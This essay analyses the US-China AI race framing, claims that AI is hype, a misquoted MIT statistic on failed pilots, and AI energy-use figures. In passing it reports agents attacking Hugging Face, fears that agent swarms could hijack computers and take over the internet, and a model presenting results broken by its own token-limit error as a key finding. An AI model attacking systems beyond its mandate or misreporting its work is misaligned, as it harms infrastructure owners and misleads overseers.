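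The premise that America must beat China supported both withholding chips from China and selling them to it, and both new public spending and the removal of rules. Because it fit opposite policies, it can't explain why policymakers chose one over another. That choice depended on a second belief, often unstated, about what winning would mean. The framing mainly made action seem urgent. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. One experiment on state legislators has partly tested this idea.

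The interests explanation fits much of this. Nvidia, which sells chips, favoured the view that America would win the race by selling them to Chinese companies, while Anthropic, which competes with those companies, favoured withholding the chips. But people who sincerely disagree about how close AGI is would split in the same way, and Biden's staff also used the framing in private, which would be surprising if it were only a pretext.

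The framing's flexibility also helps explain why it survives. Proof that AGI was decades away would badly weaken the case for Biden's chip controls but barely affect Sacks's argument about the technology stack.

### What the rebuttals deny

The early critics objected mostly to the language. In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that states and companies were competing, but warned that talk of a race, as well as a race itself, could encourage shortcuts on safety and make conflict more likely. Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", a line that Paul Scharre quotes in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

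Scharre objects to the word "arms" in "arms race". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that military competition over it does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, which is roughly that rivals build up weapons abnormally fast in response to each other. The Pentagon's budget supports his argument. Its request for AI more than doubled in three years, but only to about $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.2% of its total request.

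Yet Scharre thinks nations may well be in a *technology* race, and a defender of the race framing could borrow his historical example. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing. By 1900, after industrialising first, Europe had 62% and India had less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Scharre also warns that armies that believe they are in a race may field AI systems before testing them properly.

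Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) makes the bolder claim that China is not in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This conclusion allows that China competes in AI, but denies that the two governments have the same goal.

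Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue against the idea of a lasting win in AI. They write that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint. In their view, one side could win for good only by permanently disabling the other through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and people who mean that should say so.

They also argue that speeding up can pull a rival along, because knowledge about AI leaks:

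- Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model worked, but the release proved that the approach could succeed, and R1 followed in four months.
- Companies can train a model on a competitor's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that it attributes to three Chinese developers.

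They concede that some leads last. For decades, only a few producers have been able to make stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips, because making them takes factories and practical know-how that nobody can download. This concession matters because chips are what supporters of export controls want to withhold.

Defenders of the arms race framing also argue that if AI systems can improve themselves, a small lead might compound into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson replied in May 2026 that returns to such progress usually diminish, and that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That does not refute Arbel and Tokson, because a follower's progress could speed up too, but it gives defenders of the framing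 more support than they had in May.

The Cambridge critique mostly concerns the framing's effects on those who use it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) announces an anthology in which the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competition. Verity Harding, who directs the project, accepts that nations will inevitably compete but argues that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as the UK. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns middle powers against complacency, which gives them little reason to compete less. All of these essays are compatible with the belief that the United States and China are in a race.

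### When going fast is the best choice

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes whether people are racing from whether the incentives reward racing, two questions that most of these arguments conflate. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines champions fiercely playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Although they are playing chess, they are not in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake.

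Grace gives no numbers, so these are invented for illustration. Two countries each choose to build AI fast or carefully. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go fast, neither gets ahead and each gets 2. Suppose that every fast project has some chance of causing a disaster, in which case both countries get −10 no matter who caused it.

| This country | The other country | Payoff to this country if speed is safe | Average payoff if each fast project has a 20% chance of disaster |
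|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | Careful | 4 | 1.2 |
| Careful | Fast | 1 | −1.2 |
| Fast | Fast | 2 | −2.3 |

When speed is safe, each country does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other goes fast. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a real race, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same trap, in which racing serves each side's short-term interest but leaves everyone worse off.

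In the last column, a country does better by being careful whatever its rival does, since 3 beats 1.2 and −1.2 beats −2.3. With two fast projects, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. With these payoffs, going fast is always best when the risk per project is below about 7%, and being careful is always best above about 8%. Grace compares the situation in the last column to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

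Defenders of the framing can answer that the table understates the harm of falling behind. If falling behind a hostile power is worth −5 instead of 1, then at a 20% risk of disaster, staying careful while the other side races has an expected value of −6, compared with −2.3 for racing as well. But being careful is still the best response to a careful rival. Each country should then do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each can check that the other is holding back.

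### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and that racing could also make AI safer because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead at the critical moment by spending extra time on alignment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

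*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions several steps in this plan. China might start a preventive war before the United States got that far. A monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in Washington as easily as one in Beijing. The winning government might not use its lead to make AI safer. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Soon after the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommended, though he may simply have invested in what he already believed.

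In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for the industry to slow down because of the acceleration since the summer and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it.

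He still opposes letting China get ahead, writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they escaped those risks, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

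This position is harder to rebut than the slogan that whoever wins AI wins. Its proponents accept the critics' point that hurrying is dangerous, and they reject the claim that any restraint gives the lead away. The position also fits the revised table, where each side does best to hold back if it can verify that the other is doing the same.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he questions what it would be leading in. He argues that a better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained units, and that China may be stronger in some of these. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that it will obey Beijing. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, because he mentions the loss of control first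 and domination second. It is harder for Amodei to answer Bauschard's other warning, that an overwhelming American lead might give Beijing a reason to act against Taiwan while it still can.

Others criticized the essay from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race between companies and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked why anyone should trust the industry to police itself.

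### China's plans and the size of the gap

China's published plans mostly support the critics. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious commitment at most. The top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need.

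All this is strong evidence against the claim that Beijing was openly running a state race to AGI as of spring 2026, but weaker evidence about what Beijing wants in private or will want next year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion but limits it to what China says and does "in public", and its footnotes cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. It also notes that neither country showed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That could be changing in China, where Beijing announced draft export controls in October 2026 that, according to CNAS, may signal a shift away from openly released models.

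The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer takes this as a sign of different priorities, and Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese developers are racing in other areas, such as efficiency and adoption. But the low spending is hard to interpret, because export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and so how much they can spend on them, whatever their ambitions.

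The gap in computing power between the United States and China is large. Anthropic, which wants the controls kept, describes the democracies' lead as substantial and credits American innovation for it. Estimates from parties with less at stake also show a large gap. Bauschard cites counts showing that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions vary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

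The gap in model quality is much smaller. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that such open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The true gap may be wider because leading companies hold back stronger models.

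These figures don't fully support either side. A tenfold advantage in computing power has yielded a lead of only months, as Arbel and Tokson would expect if knowledge leaks. But China has not caught up, and defenders can reasonably credit the chip controls for some of that. Amodei writes that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, yet he would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead. If that lead is three to seven months, his plan provides much less time than he wants unless China slows down too or the lead grows.

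### Trump's change of tone in autumn 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump answered the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and concluded that "whoever wins AI wins". The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes a social media post from 14 September in which he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) adds that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change.

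Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the US and China had just held their first dialogue on AI. Early that day, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding: "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi publicly contradicted this claim about China's position within hours. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the summit.

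The Trump-Xi summit produced an agreement to keep talking and to set up a safety channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that there were "no specific new AI developments".

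On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner). In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just beforehand. Euronews' headline about the same day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to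 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government explained how the understanding would work.

Trump's words changed less than the quotes "hoax" and "I don't mind guardrails" suggest. He had already said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails". In November he set the same condition about China as in September and was still as hostile to regulation. But by then he had started to treat the risks as something to manage, and the two governments had begun to discuss them.

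One possible cause is that AI had become an election issue. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) describes concern in both parties about data centres in small towns. Trump's November remark came days after the midterm elections, too late to win votes, though the results could have influenced him. Diplomacy is another possible cause, since a president who is about to meet Xi has reasons to sound cooperative. The Hugging Face attack and the industry's warnings clearly influenced Amodei, but Trump made his "hoax" remark after both.

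No one can show that the published rebuttals played any part, and the timing offers little evidence that they did. Washington and Beijing were already considering official AI talks in spring 2026, before the Cambridge anthology appeared and months before Trump dismissed the risks. His later statements also don't reflect the rebuttals' arguments. He kept saying that China is racing, which Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes, and kept talking as if someone could win, which Arbel and Tokson dispute.

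Rebuttals sometimes reach Congress. In June 2025 Mark Beall testified to a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that a treaty might be needed. But Beall (2025) also promised that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily. He presented talks with Beijing as part of American leadership, so a committee member could accept his warning without giving up the race framing.

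## The claim that AI is only hype, and why some doubters changed their minds

People who want America to win an AI race and people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity agree that the technology is extremely powerful. Bender and Hanna think both groups overstate its power. They distinguish AI "boosters" from "doomers" and, according to Eye magazine's summary, complain that the doomers exaggerate the industry's importance while ignoring the threats it already poses to people and the planet.

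Someone who calls AI hype may be making any of four claims:

- AI's abilities are not real.
- Companies overstate those abilities.
- Investors are putting in more money than they are likely to get back.
- AI's effects on society will come slowly.

Of the four claims, only the first is that AI is nothing but hype. If it were true, the other three would hardly need arguing. But all three could also be true of a technology that works, since companies can exaggerate a good product and investors can overpay for one.

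### The case in *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna present AI hype as cover for "a small set of power-hungry actors", and much of their argument is about the words used to describe AI. GeekWire reports that they advise thinking of the image generator DALL-E as a "synthetic media extruding machine" rather than an artist. Bender said on a podcast that calling a speech transcription program "artificial intelligence" makes it sound as if it could do far more.

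The name also had a tactical origin. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, recount that the mathematician John McCarthy needed a label for a 1956 workshop that drew on several research communities, and that he wanted to keep out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Scroll.in describes AI today as "a magic word for entrepreneurs to attract startup capital".

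Bender and Hanna also separate language from thinking. People find it hard not to imagine a mind behind fluent sentences, which is a good account of why Blake Lemoine came to believe LaMDA was sentient. But a program without a mind may still be able to do difficult work.

Most of this supports the second claim, that companies exaggerate. The book also says that computers are "definitely not" about to become better than humans at everything, but that is a forecast and a separate matter. The book went to press in late 2024, so it could not have covered any of the results below.

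### What AI could do by the end of 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, which covers reasoning across many disciplines, and reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set of questions. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, a result Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may account for some of the gain.

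A sceptic can fairly object that exam scores are easy to inflate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that developers sometimes train a model to do well on a particular benchmark. The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it uses real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

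Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects, but the best score has changed so quickly that people cite outdated figures. On 8 November, a day before Anthropic's announcement, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues gave the best agent's score as 2.5%, which had been correct thirteen months earlier.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence still, because nobody has to trust a company's account of it. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis implies that its error grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

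Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that two Lean organisations endorsed the result.

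By his own account, as summarised by MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge chose the direction of the search. He began in an easier area of mathematics and moved to one where he thought he might combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No version of the argument is readable by a person. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

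So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true and have learned little about why. This limitation would matter to anyone who thinks the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but the claim that AI's abilities are nothing but marketing is still false.

### Overstatement

A company can advertise an ability that its model really has. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who takes AI's progress in mathematics very seriously, describes companies producing important theorems as "side quests" to promote their next models. To show that companies overstate, a critic has to compare what a model's published scores suggest with the results people get when they use it for work.

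Epoch AI tested models on tasks its researchers do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. In February 2026, one of its senior researchers had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. By October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

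Some of the errors were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on tokens (the units of text that models read and write) too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style.

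Epoch tested six models in its second round, in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

These tests are biased towards failure. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered tends to make the results understate what it can do. The tasks also come from one small research organisation. Still, the tests are good evidence that benchmark scores, which companies feature in their announcements, can make a model look readier for work than it is.

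People outside the companies overstate too. A theorem about primes can't support Romero's prediction that the proof "changes everything." Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more careful. He calls the model "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He also says this definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is just one task among many. Readers who remember only "almost AGI" will think he claimed much more.

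### Slow effects

The best-known case for slow effects comes from researchers who think AI's abilities are real and improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the pace of progress in the models. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think people on both sides stop there, when they should ask whether trials can become faster and remain safe.

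They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern at Epoch, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that called for judgement. A company can't hand over a job if someone has to find and fix a third of the work, so large gains in ability may produce little visible change until a model gets a whole task right. The change could then be sudden, as it was with Epoch's charts.

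### Spending and returns

Whether investors are overspending depends on future profits, so nobody can settle it yet, but share prices show what investors expect. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). The main index of chip companies fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

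Doubts about returns on AI spending were one cause of the fall in tech stocks. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), also cited worries about financing and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Of these causes, only the doubts about returns have much to do with whether AI is worth its cost. The fall therefore shows that many investors thought they had been paying too much, which gives some support to the third claim, though prices can recover just as quickly.

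The sell-off provides almost no evidence for or against the first claim. Many people lost their savings in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, but the trains still ran. The Riemann proof came two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off.

### The 95% statistic

The most quoted number in the argument about returns is that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab published in July 2025. The report contains three statements that people have run together:

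- 95% of organisations are getting no return on generative AI.
- 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are extracting millions in value, while most show no measurable effect on profit and loss.
- 5% of custom AI tools for companies reach production, meaning that staff use them in daily work.

These count different things. The first is about organisations, and the second is about pilots, with a strict definition of success. The third is about whether a company adopted a tool at all, regardless of what it earned. For example, suppose that 100 companies consider a custom tool, 20 run a pilot and 5 put it into use. Only 5% of the companies that considered the tool adopted it, but 25% of those that tried it did, so the failure rate for pilots would be 75%.

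The sample was small. According to Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, the researchers conducted 52 interviews with executives, collected 153 survey responses at conferences, and measured outcomes about six months after a pilot. Some press accounts described a larger sample. OODA Loop's *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing* mentions 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

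If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it would represent about three companies. Even in a random sample, three out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. People who attend a conference and agree to answer questions are not a random sample.

Nobody outside the project can say which sample the 5% came from. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the key chart gives no sample sizes. The same chart shows 40% of companies successfully adopting general-purpose language models, a rate Futuriom thought was decent. BigDATAwire objected that the report counts a pilot without sustained profit as a failure even if it did some good. According to BigDATAwire, the report also found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for internal projects. Those rates are hard to reconcile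 with a 95% failure rate unless they describe a different group of projects, and the report does not make clear whether they do.

The misquotation began early, on 18 August 2025, when Estrada (2025) wrote in the headline of *MIT report*, in Fortune, that 95% of pilots "are failing". A day later, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gave the report's own wording about organisations, under a headline about failed investments. By 21 August traders had sold AI shares, partly because of the report and partly because of remarks by Sam Altman. Fortune (2025) explained that day that investors had read the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the research had found.

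The criticism came quickly and was easy to find. Eight days after Estrada's article, Bordoloi's *95% Companies Failing with AI?* (2025) called the report "misread by all". This criticism seems to have made little difference to later users of the number. James repeated the number for Space Daily in July 2026, in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*, and Blake did so on 2 November in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (2026).

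The Ukrainian technology site Gagadget also ran the finding as news, in an article by Дорошенко, *Звіт MIT NANDA*, and published versions in German, Spanish, Polish and Russian. These are small outlets, and nobody seems to have counted how often larger ones still use the figure. The wording softened a little. James and Blake wrote that the pilots produced no measurable return, whereas in Estrada's headline they were failing, but both still applied the 95% to pilots. Both also blamed the companies using AI and not the models, which makes the statistic weak support for the view that the technology doesn't work.

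The number was also out of date by then. It described what companies had managed by mid-2025, before the best agent could complete even 3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even a perfect survey from that time would be a poor guide to pilots in November 2026. Zava proposes that managers keep a card for each number they use to make decisions and mark it as licensed, expired or retired.

The statistic appeals to people partly because many pilots do stall. A 2026 survey of more than 3,000 executives by the consultancy Deloitte is a better source for this, but writers have muddled it in a similar way. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) applies the 25% to pilots, whereas Blake applies it to organisations. The 95% figure also survives because the report behind it doesn't explain the calculation, so critics can say that the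 number is unsupported but can't offer a corrected one.

### Who changed their minds

Patel is the clearest case of a prominent commentator who publicly changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

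His main reason is mathematics. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, had not joined ideas together into new discoveries. Since then models had gone from barely solving high school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. An OpenAI model took 88 hours to do it. (This was the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis fell a week after his essay and played no part in it.)

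Patel argues that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Much of AI research can be checked this way, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes a model better at predicting text it has not seen. Patel concludes that AI should soon do AI research as well as people can, and would then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress would carry over to other kinds of work, as earlier advances did.

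The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because they care more about whether a method works than why it works. Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers are a harder objection to answer, because those agents were attempting AI research itself.

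Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. The evaluation group METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. He adds two figures from the companies themselves, which a sceptic about hype would discount. The OpenAI researchers who used internal coding agents most heavily increased their use from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day over the summer, though this measures use and not results. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

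Patel never thought AI was only hype. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. He has changed his forecast but still thinks this is true. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), called advanced AI transformative in November 2026, but they had already said as much in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, published that month by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that calling AI "normal" did not understate its impact, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. They still expect the effects to be slow, as they did then. Describing this as a change of mind would repeat the mistake of treating the four claims as one.

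Others changed their minds less, or not at all. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Someone who thought AI was a con would be unlikely to make those forecasts. Bender was still arguing in 2026 that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. One of Patel's readers asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. The reader did, and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all."

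Patel's case is limited evidence that demonstrations persuade people who are unmoved by arguments. It is only one case, and the evidence for its cause is his own account. He had also spent months debating the question, and one of the people he thanks for working on the essay with him is Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of imminent superintelligence. Separating the effect of the theorems from that of the conversations would require a similar commentator who had the same debates but never saw the theorems. Published essays probably also overrepresent people who changed their minds, since they have a reason to write about it and people who see no reason to change usually don't.

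A narrower explanation fits all these cases better, which is that doubters change their minds when a result answers their specific doubt. The mathematics answered a doubt that Patel had raised publicly with Amodei two years earlier. It had no bearing on Bender's objection to the name, and little on what Kapoor and colleagues say about institutions and open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models at regular intervals. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the response from Kapoor's group would be better evidence than Patel's essay, because the group stated its doubt before the result came in.

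## Energy and water figures that were traced and corrected

Claims about AI's electricity and water use fall outside the three framings, but they are easier to trace than claims about minds or motives because they include numbers. A reader can look up a number's source, redo the arithmetic and see who kept using the number after a correction.

### Ten times a Google search

Between 2023 and 2025, journalists and research institutes often repeated that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search, or about 3 watt-hours (Wh). That would run a 10-watt light bulb for 18 minutes. The claim combines a number from 2009 with a remark from 2023.

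The figure of 0.3 Wh per Google search, which became half of the later claim about AI, came from Google's correction of a critic's estimate. Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist, had calculated that a typical search produced 7 grams of carbon dioxide. eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims* quotes Urs Hölzle, a senior vice president at Google, who said this was many times too high and that a search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours (0.3 Wh). Google (2009) called the energy per search "minimal".

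The remark came from John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2023 he told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than an ordinary search. He was talking about money, and the story, which the Inquirer ran as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), was about the expense of adding AI to a search engine.

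That October, Alex de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied the two figures to get 3 Wh (0.3 Wh × 10). He also reached a similar result from an estimate of server numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis had suggested that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT. At 6.5 kilowatts each, running at full power all day, those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours. Dividing that by 195 million daily requests gives 2.9 Wh per request.

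The second estimate, which made 3 Wh look reliable by matching the first, depended on a guess about how much text people exchange with ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* notes that SemiAnalysis assumed 2,000 tokens of output per request, or about 1,500 words. Answers in one large collection of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 300 tokens.

De Vries had written "at most" 2.9 Wh, warned against extreme expectations in either direction, and suggested that regulators consider making companies disclose their resource use. Others repeated the figure without this context. In June 2024, The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited the figure to reports by Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). In February 2025, days before a global AI summit in Paris, AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited the tenfold comparison to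 the International Energy Agency (IEA). Readers saw a respected institution's name and had no way of knowing about the chairman's remark.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, measured how far the claim had spread. They searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and analysed 100 articles published by 11 April 2025. Of these, 53% gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and another 22% gave a different precise figure, probably derived from the same one. Only 5% urged caution or explained that nobody outside the companies knew the true number.

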